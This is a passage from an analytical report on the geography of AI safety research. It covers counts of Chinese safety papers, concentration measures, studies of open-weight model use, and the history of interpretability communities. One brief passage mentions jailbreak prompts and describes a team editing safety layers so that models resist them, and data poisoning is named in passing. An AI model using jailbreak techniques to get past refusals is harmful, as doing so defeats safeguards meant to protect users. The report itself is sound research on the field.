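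Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) reports an average of about 7 Chinese safety papers a month in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The estimates above imply that the broader American count included some 150 to 180 a month in 2024. Concordia's narrower definition would therefore exclude roughly nine in ten of the Chinese papers in the American count, even before adding the Chinese-language papers which that count misses.

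The 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China*, released on 14 July, counted 57 papers from China in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025 (EconoTimes, *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear*, 2026). Single months can be misleading, but the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), who consulted the same database, gives a similar figure of 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026. The host also estimates that the US and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month, but that range came from asking AI chatbots and shouldn't be treated as a count.

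Concordia AI also tracks research groups, which is more relevant to whether new centres have emerged. The last two or three people named on a paper have usually guided the work, and Concordia AI calls a group "key" if one of its researchers is listed there on at least three frontier safety papers. The number of key groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December 2024. Concordia AI suggested that more Chinese researchers were making safety a primary focus. Some of the increase may instead come from the database's growth. If the three papers could come from any point in the database, a laboratory that published only occasionally would eventually qualify.

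EconoTimes reported that the July 2026 edition listed 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-authored about one paper in ten. Since late 2024, monthly output has roughly tripled, while the number of key groups has risen by only a sixth. If the criteria stayed the same, most of the recent growth came from established groups publishing more, or from new groups that haven't yet led three papers. But the comparison is uncertain because Concordia AI has raised its threshold before, which cut its list from 13 groups to 11 in 2024.

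The groups also cluster within China, mainly in Beijing and Shanghai, according to Concordia AI. Concordia left ByteDance's group off its map because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the US. In July 2026 Tsinghua opened an AI safety hub in Beijing. Its founders want it to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, according to Cognitive Revolution, and they plan to bring in foreign researchers and send students abroad. This looks more like a second center of research forming than research spreading across the country.

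### How concentrated the field is

Rough yearly estimates suggest that AI safety papers were spread more evenly across the ten largest producing countries in 2024 than in 2019. The US share of the ten countries' papers fell from 48% to 30%, while China's rose from about 14% to 26% and India's from 2% to 12%. The Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration, fell from 0.27 to 0.19, equivalent to going from 3.7 equal producers to 5.3. Without China, the index fell from 0.34 to 0.22, or from 2.9 equal producers to 4.5.

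By this measure, the field became less concentrated whether or not China is counted. In Hung's figures, AI research as a whole became more concentrated, because China had grown large enough to dominate it. In safety research, China started far behind the US, so its growth has made the field more even so far. The index would rise again if China overtook the US and kept widening its lead.

The calculation uses full counts and leaves out every country beyond the ten largest, both of which weaken it. Assuming equal yearly increases instead of a constant growth rate makes little difference. The number of equal producers then rises from 3.5 to 5.2.

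It is harder to judge how widely the research has spread, because the lists cover only the top ten countries. No country in Africa or Latin America is in the top ten for either all papers or highly cited ones, so each published at most 931 papers in six years, under 2% of the total. Some may have grown quickly from nothing, which these lists would not show.

ETO's country figures don't measure the effect of open-weight models, because they don't record which model, if any, a paper used. An Indian paper that explains how a small image classifier classifies X-rays adds as much to India's total as one that examines the activations of a downloaded language model. The period covered is also a poor fit, since four of the six years came before strong open-weight models were released regularly, and the data ends just before the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025.

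ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay describes safety labels, made with the same model, for OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research. Other researchers could use these labels to update the country counts with 2025 and 2026 data and to divide the credit for joint papers. They would still have to read the papers to find out which models each study used and whether it needed the weights.

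## Who publishes research that uses open models

Finding out whether a paper depends on an open-weight model requires examining its contents, and two studies have done this on a large scale. Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified by hand the papers that needed a model's weights. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, used software to search 21 million papers for language models that the researchers had worked with, then compared papers with and without ties to China.

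Both studies cover research of every kind, and neither counts safety papers separately. CSET's sample includes a team at Cairo University that joined an image model to a language model to draft reports on chest X-rays. This is a good example of what free weights allow outside the established centres, but it is medical research.

### How CSET chose its papers

Miller and colleagues started from eight families of open models. A family is a group of related models that a developer releases under one name. Each family had to date from April 2024 or earlier, be among the most downloaded on Hugging Face, and appear at least four times on the site's performance leaderboard. The researchers waived the download and leaderboard requirements for two families from the Chinese company Alibaba to make the list less American.

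They then searched the Merged Academic Corpus, the database behind ETO's counts, for papers that named a model family in the title or abstract. They dropped papers with fewer than two citations and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family.

| Family | Developer | Papers with two or more citations | Papers reviewed | Papers that needed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI, US | 1,163 | 100 | 49 |
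| Llama-2 (2023) | Meta, US | 522 | 100 | 58 |
| Falcon (2023) | TII, United Arab Emirates | 229 | 100 | 12 |
| Qwen (2023) | Alibaba, China | 35 | 35 | 11 |
| Mistral (2023) | Mistral AI, France | 197 | 100 | 66 |
| Qwen-1.5 (2024) | Alibaba, China | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Phi-3 (2024) | Microsoft, US | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama-3 (2024) | Meta, US | 226 | 100 | 50 |

The last column adds up to 258, but some papers used more than one model family, so it covers 242 different papers, dated 2019 to 2024. Many of the excluded papers mentioned a model without using it. The researchers also excluded papers that only prompted an open model, because anyone can prompt a closed one too.

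### What researchers did with the weights

| Use | What it involves | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Training a model further for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examination | Studying parameters, activations or other internals | 27% |
| Compression | Shrinking a model so that it needs less memory or computation | 27% |
| Modification | Altering a model in ways the other categories don't cover | 16% |
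| Continued pretraining | Broadening a model's general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% |
| Combination | Joining several models, or parts of them | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different chips and devices | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did more than one of these things. Most of the fine-tuning added new data, often to make a model better at a subject. Researchers at Ohio State University, for instance, trained several open models on chemistry problems, and one of them beat GPT-4 on many chemistry tasks.

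Safety researchers use the same techniques. A team in Singapore examined Llama-2 and Mistral models, identified a few layers critical for safety, and edited those layers so that the models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In CSET's scheme, this counts as both examination and modification.

The categories describe what researchers did to a model, whatever their purpose, so the share of papers in the examination category (27%) only roughly indicates how much of the sample is interpretability research. That share is about 70 papers, which would be too few to compare more than two or three countries even if all of them were interpretability research.

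For comparison, Miller and colleagues looked at papers naming two closed model families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. They found 129 papers that used the models, all of which prompted them and none of which fine-tuned a closed model. OpenAI sold limited fine-tuning through its API, but a separate search found only eight papers that had used it.

The contrast is partly a product of the study's design. The study excluded papers that only prompted open models, so it was almost certain to show a difference in how people use open and closed models. But the closed-model result is informative by itself, because it suggests that few researchers who lacked weights found another way to do this kind of work.

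### Where the authors worked

About 65% of the papers had an author at a US organisation, and 37% had only US authors. The figures for China were 38% and 18%. About 12% of papers had authors in both countries. The next largest contributors were the UK and Canada with 6% each, Singapore with 5% and Switzerland with 4%.

Counting papers with authors in both countries only once, 91% of the papers had an author in the US or China. About 35% of the papers had authors in more than one country, and nearly all of those included someone in the US or China. Researchers elsewhere co-authored about a quarter of the papers with someone in one of those two countries.

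These contributions are highly concentrated. If we take each country's percentage as its output, the output of the six largest contributors is as concentrated as it would be if 2.7 countries contributed equally. In ETO's field-wide count, the same calculation for the six countries with the most highly cited safety papers gives 3.4. The samples differ too much to show that open-model research is more concentrated than safety research, but the comparison provides no evidence that open weights had spread influential work more widely by 2024.

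Miller and colleagues don't report the order of authors, so their figures give only a range for the share of papers each country led. A paper with authors in only one country must have its first and last authors there. The US therefore led between 37% and 65% of the papers, China between 18% and 38%, and all other countries together between 9% and 45%. The last range is too wide to be of much use, but the list of papers is online, so anyone could look up the author order and narrow it.

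Universities and other educational organisations contributed to 87% of the papers and companies to 50%, and 35% were joint work between the two. Miller and colleagues note that universities benefit from open models because they often can't afford to build their own, but think the universities' share is high mainly because academics publish more.

The company papers show that researchers who use an open model did not always need its public release. Researchers at Meta, for example, increased the amount of text that Llama-2 could process. Meta built Llama-2, so its staff could have done this work even if the company had never released the weights.

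### How the selection favours established producers

Miller and colleagues took only the most-cited papers, which favoured countries whose work other researchers habitually cite. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 million publications in all fields from 2000 to 2022 in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*. After allowing for distance and each city's publication output, they found that other countries consistently preferred to cite American work and cited Chinese work less than expected. The gap for Chinese work narrowed over time.

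Language-processing research, which is closer to the subject here, has similar gaps. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) covers about 70,000 papers from the field's main archive and finds that the gaps remain among papers from the same venue or subfield.

Among the ten countries that published most, papers from the most-cited country averaged only about 3.5 more citations than papers from the least-cited country after a year or two, but about 23 more after 15 years. This widening gap matters for the GPT-2 papers, which had the most time to collect citations and of which CSET reviewed only the top 9%.

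Rungta and colleagues also found that countries differed much less in median citations than in average citations. In 2021 the median was 6 for the US and 3 for India. A small number of very highly cited papers therefore accounts for much of the American lead, and a rule that keeps the top 100 will tend to select those papers.

China probably lost less from this rule than other countries. Hung found that China has recently held the largest share of highly cited AI publications. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of its annual AI Index, reports that China produced 33 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. CSET's figure of 38% is in the same range. Countries such as India, where output is growing quickly but few papers attract many citations, probably lost more.

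Miller and colleagues attribute the American lead partly to their sample being mostly English-language research. A paper in Chinese or Portuguese was less likely to be included.

The dates may matter most. The April 2024 cut-off excludes DeepSeek R1 and all the later Qwen models. CSET ran its searches between September 2024 and January 2025, so a group that first took up open models in mid-2024 had only a few months to publish a paper and collect two citations. Miller and colleagues chose the cut-off so that they could see the papers' influence, but it also removes most of the newcomers that a study of geographic spread would need to find.

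The sample is therefore poor evidence about geographic reach. If a country appears in it, researchers there have taken part in influential work with open weights. But a country may be missing even if its researchers have done plenty of this work, because the work was too recent or too little cited to qualify.

People's choice of models has changed since then. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) estimates that by March 2026 Chinese open language models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones had 723 million. The share of newly published fine-tuned versions and other adaptations that were based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The report classifies models by where the developer has its headquarters, so these figures don't show where the people downloading them live. Automated systems also inflate the totals by repeatedly downloading the same small models.

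### Searching 21 million papers

Dunivin avoids the problem of citations by searching the full texts of papers, including uncited ones. The texts come from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, which held 21.3 million different papers in July 2026. But Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who used data from the same provider in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, warn that these data mainly cover English-language publications.

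The search had four steps:

1. A dictionary of model names found possible matches in 339,787 papers.
2. For names with other meanings, a classifier checked whether the text was about the language model. "Solar", for example, is a model but usually refers to the sun. This left 220,844 papers.
3. Another classifier separated models that the authors had used from models they had only mentioned, leaving 178,531.
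4. A last classifier removed statements in which authors disclose that they had help from AI, usually to polish their writing. This left 167,451.

Of these papers, 157,446 appeared between January 2023 and June 2026. The classifiers make mistakes. The one that distinguishes use from mention agreed with its training labels on 89% of test passages, which is accurate enough to show broad trends in a sample of this size.

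"Use" has a much wider meaning here than in CSET's study. It includes prompting an open model through a company's website or API, which doesn't require the weights. An increase in the use of open models may therefore include a lot of research that people could have done with a closed model.

Dunivin then split the papers by how many model families they used. About 40% used one family and 60% used two or more. Authors who compare models usually include both open and closed ones, so their selection is weak evidence of which they prefer. Dunivin therefore treats the single-family papers, whose authors had to choose, as better evidence of preference and as a rough sample of applied research. The multi-family papers are more often research on AI itself.

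This is a sensible way to study choice, but it makes the results less useful for safety research. Researchers who develop a new jailbreak normally test it on several families, perhaps Llama, Qwen and GPT, so their paper would be in the multi-family group. All of Dunivin's results about China come from the single-family group, so the geographic findings may leave out much of the robustness research that open weights are supposed to help.

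### The rise of open models

In 2026, 44.0% of papers that used only one model family chose an open-weight one. GPT's share of single-family papers fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, while Qwen's rose to 22.0%. Llama's share reached 12.0% in 2025, then fell to 8.6%. Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices. Among papers that used more than one family, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family.

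Trišović and colleagues studied how scientists use foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. These include models that process images or biological data. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open. Most were image models, and only about a quarter were language models. Use of closed models grew much faster, by 423% a year between 2020 and 2023, compared with 24% for open ones.

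On this reading, researchers were returning to open models after a short period in which the best-known language models were closed. The rise to 44.0% is therefore less likely to reflect new people gaining access to research, since many of these researchers could have been using open image models for years.

### Chinese institutions and Chinese models

Dunivin found a country for the first or last author of 48,129 single-family papers and sorted the papers into three groups. In 28.9% of the papers, at least one of these two authors worked at a Chinese institution. In another 11.5%, neither had a known Chinese affiliation, but at least one had a name that a classifier identified as Chinese. The remaining 59.6% had no observed link to China. A name doesn't show where someone lives or their nationality, and Dunivin uses it only as a rough sign of a possible connection.

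After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin found that papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model, compared with papers that had no China link. The odds are the probability $p$ that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds ratio of 2.23 multiplies the odds that a paper uses an open model, not the probability. Suppose that, among papers of a certain kind, 25% of those without a China link use one. Their odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 2.23 gives odds of 0.74 for papers with a China link, which is a probability of 43%.

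The ratio was 2.87 before adjusting for research field, so part of the difference is because Chinese researchers publish more in fields where open models are popular. For papers with a Chinese-named author outside China, the ratio was only 1.23.

Almost all of the difference comes from Chinese models. The next table gives the adjusted probabilities for 2026.

| | Chinese institution | No observed China link |
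|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight model | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| Any open-weight model | 52.1% | 27.7% |

(The last row is the sum of the other two.)

Researchers in China use non-Chinese open models, such as Llama and Mistral, slightly less than researchers elsewhere do, which suggests that they don't simply value openness more. Dunivin concludes that researchers choose models for a combination of price, performance, language and local support, and that the models offering it happen to have open weights. The data can't show which of these factors matters most.

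Researchers in China were already using open weights before they had strong domestic models, and many seem to have switched quickly from foreign open models to Chinese ones. In CSET's sample, 38% of the papers had Chinese authors, but Chinese model families account for only 17 of the 258 entries, so at least four in five of the papers with Chinese authors must have used a family from another country. In Dunivin's 2026 estimates, about 70% of the open models chosen at Chinese institutions were Chinese.

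Outside China, two-thirds of open-model use still involved models from other countries. But in three years, the use of Chinese models in papers with no China link had risen to 9.2%, from 0.3% in 2023.

### Who accounts for the increase

Among papers with known countries, the share using open-weight models rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in the first half of 2026, an increase of 23.1 percentage points before rounding. This could have happened because researchers in each group started using open models more, or because the groups that already used them heavily came to write a larger share of the papers.

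To separate these effects, let $a_g$ and $b_g$ be the shares of group $g$'s papers that used open models in 2023 and in 2026, and let $u_g$ and $v_g$ be the group's shares of all papers in the same two years. The increase is then

$$\sum_g \frac{u_g + v_g}{2}\,(b_g - a_g) \;+\; \sum_g \frac{a_g + b_g}{2}\,(v_g - u_g)$$

The fractions are averages over the two years. The first sum measures changes in what each group uses, and the second measures changes in who writes the papers. Dunivin found 23.9 points for the first and −0.8 for the second. The increase in this sample came from researchers changing their choice of model, and changes in the balance between the groups contributed nothing to it.

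| Group | Approximate share of 2026 papers | Contribution to the increase | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese institution | 25% | 10.2 points | 44% |
| Chinese-named author elsewhere | 14% | 3.7 points | 16% |
| No observed China link | 61% | 9.2 points | 40% |

Relative to their number, papers from Chinese institutions contributed almost three times as much to the increase as papers with no China link. Still, papers with no China link contributed 9.2 points, which shows that open models became considerably more popular among researchers with no visible connection to China. (This figure is unrelated to the 9.2% in the previous table.)

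The figures don't show where those researchers are, because the group with no China link combines Stanford and Oxford with universities in Nairobi and São Paulo. All 9.2 points could have come from institutions that were already prominent, or a large part could have come from places that had published little before. The study can't measure reach because it reports no country except China, and its only figure for concentration is China's share of one kind of paper.

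This study comes closer to measuring lead authorship than CSET's because it looks only at first and last authors. But it puts a paper in the Chinese group if either of them has a Chinese affiliation. A paper written by a student in Shanghai under a supervisor in Boston counts the same as one whose authors all work in Shanghai. The results therefore can't distinguish countries that supply first authors from those that set the direction of research.

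A more basic problem is that adoption rates don't measure where research is done. If every laboratory switched from GPT to Qwen, the use of open models would rise sharply, but each country's share of research would stay the same. Dunivin set out to explain which models researchers choose, and does so convincingly. Finding out whether the geography of research has changed would require counting how many papers each place produces, and who leads them, before and after open models became available.

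### The papers with no known country

The second sum in the decomposition, which covers changes in who writes the papers, bears most directly on geography. It is also the least reliable, because many papers have no recorded affiliation. Dunivin took affiliations from the OpenAlex catalogue. Where a paper's record had no country, Dunivin looked up the first and last authors' profiles and used any institution listed there for the year of publication. The table shows the share of single-family papers with a known country before and after this step.

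| Papers | From the paper's record | After checking author profiles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 42.6% | 77.1% |
| Using a closed model | 50.1% | 82.1% |
| Using an open-weight model | 25.9% | 65.9% |
| Using Qwen | 12.4% | 49.6% |
| Using Qwen, 2026 only | 8.9% | 39.5% |

The papers most important to the question are thus the most likely to be missing from the analysis by country. Of the roughly 3,500 single-family papers that used Qwen in the first half of 2026, about 2,100 had no known country. This is also why papers using open models make up only 35.8% of the analysis by country, compared with 44.0% of all single-family papers. The difference implies that in 2026 a paper using an open model was about 30% less likely to have a known country than one using a closed model.

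Some of the papers with no identified country are probably Chinese. For 2026, Dunivin found a country for 62.8% of papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name and for 77.2% of other papers. In earlier years, the rate was slightly higher for the Chinese-named group. If most of the Qwen papers with no identified country came from China, China's contribution to the increase would be larger than 10.2 points. Dunivin therefore warns against reading the small negative figure as a fall in China's share of the research.

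OpenAlex has other weaknesses that could hide work from less prominent places. *Beyond openness* (2025) reports that OpenAlex's records of Chinese journal articles often lack a DOI, the standard identifier that Dunivin used to match papers to authors. The loss may be small, since the corpus is mostly in English. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) recommends filling in missing affiliations, particularly for traditionally less visible countries and institutions.

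Dunivin suspects that many of the Chinese authors without a known country are new to publishing. This is the likeliest explanation for the recent gap, although the way OpenAlex collects its data could also be responsible. Looking up author profiles works badly for people who haven't already published with an affiliation. If that is the reason, a first-time author in Lagos or Lima who used Qwen would be just as likely to drop out of the sample. This would be a particular problem for a study of geographic spread, because such authors are the ones who would show that open models had brought research to new places.

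## Where interpretability and robustness work on open models is done

Google released the weights of BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and OpenAI released those of GPT-2 in 2019. Researchers in any country could therefore study the internals of a language model years before Meta released Llama or Alibaba released Qwen, and many did. Whether the newer models brought interpretability and robustness research to new places depends on where people were already doing it.

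### Two interpretability communities

Two groups study the internals of language models, and they started in different places. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell the history of both. They published in the older tradition and sometimes criticize the newer one sharply.

The older community came out of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. From about 2016 its members tested whether neural networks had learned grammar. One common tool was the probe. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer while the model reads a particular word. The researcher trains a small classifier to guess a property of the word, such as whether it is a noun, from $h$ alone:

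$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $p$ gives a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. If the classifier does well, $h$ contains information about nouns, but the model may never use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that badly designed probes seemed to extract more from random numbers than from a trained model. Some researchers therefore began to intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the model's output changed too.

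The community held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. The workshop quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which by 2020 had given the subject its own track at the main conference. These researchers worked at universities in several countries. The report on the first workshop had three authors, two at Tilburg in the Netherlands and one at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Yonatan Belinkov, whom Saphra and Wiegreffe call a founder of BlackboxNLP, is a professor at the Technion in Haifa.

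The newer community began in San Francisco. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts about image models that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the work from methods that only highlight the pixels that influenced a decision. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, in the same city, and turned to language models. One of their best-known findings is that when a model is given a sequence such as "ABABA", some of its components find an earlier "A" and others attend to whatever followed it, so the model predicts "B".

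Many who joined this community came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they were drawn to the argument that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. The MATS fellowship became an important way into the field. Language researchers complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results. Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree, but they also credit the newcomers with making the field popular and attracting money to it.

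By 2021, people far from the hubs had been studying the internals of open language models for years. But the newer community grew up around San Francisco Bay, where it had employers, funders, and models that nobody outside the companies could download.

This history also makes keyword counts risky. Many of the older researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" once it had become fashionable, so if a search for "mechanistic interpretability" finds more papers from Haifa or Amsterdam after 2023, some of the increase may come from researchers relabeling familiar work. Counts also err in the other direction, because databases of papers miss most of what the newer community posted on forums before mid-2023 and therefore understate how much of the early work came from the hubs.

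### Both fields before the chat models

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped interpretability and robustness research shortly before chat models transformed both areas. They used a database at Georgetown's CSET that groups papers into clusters based on citations between them. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained safety keywords and at least half were about AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then read samples of titles and abstracts and kept the eight clusters with enough relevant papers. Three of the eight were about robustness and two were about interpretability.

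| Area | Papers in the clusters | Relevant papers (estimate) | Leading regions by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | 5,600 | US first, with China growing fast |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | 4,200 | US first, EU a close second, China well behind |

(The estimates multiply each cluster's size by the share of sampled papers that the researchers judged relevant.)

The robustness clusters were mainly about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The classic ones were altered photographs. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, while the other two also included much work on data poisoning, testing and verification. The clusters held almost no papers before 2014 and grew very quickly from about 2017. By 2020 the US and China already had large groups of robustness researchers, and the European Union and the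 rest of the world were each publishing a growing number of papers.

Interpretability research was distributed differently across regions. Toner and Acharya suggest that European researchers may have taken it up because of the EU's 2016 data protection law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. If Toner and Acharya are right, the law moved this branch of safety research towards Europe before open chat models could have done so.

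Their interpretability figures leave out much of the work described above. They considered a cluster on language models that included research on how these models represent language, but dropped it because most of its papers were about building and testing models. The EU's strong second place therefore comes mainly from research on image classifiers and on extracting rules from networks. Including the language work would probably have made Europe look even stronger, given where the older community's members worked.

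Chinese interpretability research remained weak into the period of open chat models. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a forum post about Concordia AI's 2023 survey, describes Chinese robustness research as internationally notable and interpretability work as mostly about computer vision. In spring 2024 Concordia AI still found robustness strong and interpretability scarce, though some of the scarcity came from its rule excluding smaller models. By 2026 the Chinese technical papers covered in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter, included work on mechanistic interpretability, which indicates some activity but not how much.

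### Who helps to set the agenda

Two long reviews tried to define what mechanistic interpretability researchers should work on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the field's unsolved questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether understanding models makes them safer. Both list their authors' institutions.

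| | Sharkey and colleagues | Barez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 29 | 27 |
| Authors with no US or UK institution | 2 (7%) | 9 (33%) |
| Where those authors work | Israel 1, Australia 1 | Israel 4, Canada 2, Switzerland 1, Germany 1, United Arab Emirates and Canada 1 |
| Authors at institutions in China, India, Africa or Latin America | 0 | 0 |

At first sight the field's leadership spread out a good deal in under two years. At least 16 of the 29 authors in 2025 belonged to organisations with their main office in the Bay Area or London, including six at Apollo Research, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. In 2026 at most eight of the 27 had any such affiliation. (Some of these organisations employ people remotely, so an author's desk may be somewhere else.)

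Most of the difference probably comes from who invited the authors. Apollo Research, a London organisation, put together the 2025 review for Schmidt Sciences, a funder. Fazl Barez, who led the 2026 review, works at Oxford and at Martian, a San Francisco company. Seven of that review's 27 authors are affiliated with Oxford and six with Martian. Only two people, Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, are on both author lists. If the field had kept the same leaders and only added new countries, the lists should overlap more.

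The 2026 review, which Naomi Saphra co-wrote, also brought the two communities together. Nine of its authors have no US or UK institution, and at least four of those nine had published on the internals of neural networks by 2022. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal co-wrote an early paper on probes in 2017, and Hassan Sajjad was studying translation models that same year. Yanai Elazar published a method for testing probes causally in 2021, and Geva was already tracing how predictions form inside language models. Three more work at Tel Aviv, the Technion and Bengio's non-profit LawZero, alongside people with a long record in the area. The other two are in Lugano and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany.

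An invitation to join such a review reflects a researcher's standing and is a poor measure of how much research a place produces. China, for example, is now by most counts one of the two largest producers of AI safety papers, yet none of the 56 author positions went to someone at a Chinese institution. People in Shanghai or Beijing may do plenty of interpretability research without having any part in deciding, at least in English, which problems matter.

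### What can be counted

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability or robustness papers by institution for 2025 or 2026. Workshop programmes are a natural source for one, but only if they name authors' institutions. BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* lists the workshop's 28 full papers from 2025 by submission type, with abstracts. The programme of NEMI (2025), a New England workshop on mechanistic interpretability, gives only titles and presenters. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report that the workshop they were proposing to continue drew over 600 people at NeurIPS 2025. That figure shows the subject's popularity but not where those people work.

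Two recent reviews don't fill the gap because neither recorded affiliations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) recorded the model each study examined, the model's size, the technique used and whether the code was public. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five leading conferences by topic. In that sample, papers with a language-model keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Raw totals by country would therefore be misleading, since nearly every country with a computer science department could report rapid growth.

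Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the nearest recent figures. Its analysts used keywords to find papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences and sorted them into four overlapping topics. Papers on security and safety, which should include most robustness research, more than doubled from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025. Papers on transparency and explainability, the closest topic to interpretability, rose only from 393 to 405. The keywords may miss interpretability papers that use terms like "circuits" or "features" instead, but robustness still seems to account for much more of the recent growth.

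Unfortunately Stanford HAI gives countries only for the four topics together.

| Papers on responsible AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| United States | 788 | 394 |
| China | 322 | 812 |
| Singapore | – | 112 |
| United Kingdom | – | 103 |
| Hong Kong | – | 98 |

The US share fell from 62% to 26% in a single year, while China's rose from 25% to 53%. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. The full size of the shift is hard to believe. American researchers would have had to halve their output at these conferences while total output grew by a fifth. The earlier collapse in ETO's American figures also resulted largely from how affiliations were recorded. China's conference output may well have grown strongly, but another year of data would help show how strongly.

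Taken at face value, the 2025 figures don't show a wide base. Credit among the ten largest producers is as concentrated as if 3.8 producers shared it equally, or 4.8 if China is excluded. Stanford HAI also reports that more countries now contribute, but that European output fell in both 2024 and 2025.

Movement among institutions is easier to see in research on language models as a whole. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. Its affiliation data is unusually complete. When the OpenAlex catalogue listed no institution for a paper, the team used the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B to extract it from the first page, and they looked up the remaining ones by hand.

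Companies led at first, with Google in first or second place every year until 2023. By 2024 Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. Xia and colleagues think access to open models is one likely reason for the universities' rise, though they didn't test this. The ranking of countries changed much less. The US and China were first and second throughout, the UK was nearly always third, and Hong Kong, the main newcomer near the top, reached fourth. These papers range from chatbots to robotics, so we can't tell from them whether interpretability followed the same path.

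### Interpretability groups outside the hubs

No count is available, so individual groups are the best evidence, and each can be checked against the earlier definition of a new centre. The cases here are fairly easy to trace, so they favour groups with some reputation.

Outside the US and the UK, Israel has the strongest concentration of interpretability researchers on either author list. Belinkov finished a doctorate at MIT in 2018 on the internal representations of translation and speech models, then went to the Technion. In 2022, Belinkov and researchers at MIT and Northeastern University in Boston published ROME, a method for finding and editing facts stored in a language model, using the open model GPT-2 XL. Geva, at Tel Aviv, helped organise the first workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024. Younger researchers also seem to be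 entering the field, including Adi Simhi at the Technion and Or David Shafran at Tel Aviv, who both co-wrote the 2026 review.

These groups would count as new centres if they hadn't already been leading their own work for years. BERT and GPT-2 first made that work possible, and Llama and its successors gave them models closer to the frontier to study.

Northeastern comes closest to passing. David Bau, who leads the group there, previously studied what individual units in image models respond to. The group has continued to publish on language models since ROME, including a 2024 paper whose first author, Eric Todd, is at Northeastern. In August 2025 the university hosted the second NEMI workshop, which accepted enough work to need more than one poster session. Six of the 29 authors in the 2025 review were at Northeastern, MIT or Harvard, so Boston has begun to look like a centre in its own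 right. Boston is outside both main hubs, and open weights were essential to the Northeastern group's work. But the group is across the river from MIT, so it was hardly isolated, and it adds no new country to the field.

Fudan University in Shanghai is the clearest example of a group using a recent open model to enter interpretability research. Concordia AI's 2024 survey already listed Fudan's language-processing group as a key safety group. The papers it highlighted were about making models forget information, marking AI-generated text, the safety of models that use software tools, and teaching AI agents social norms, and none was about interpretability. In October 2024, Fudan researchers released Llama Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

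Sparse autoencoders address an awkward fact about neural networks, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In the basic version, a second, much smaller program expands the activations $h$ into a longer list $f$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

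$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

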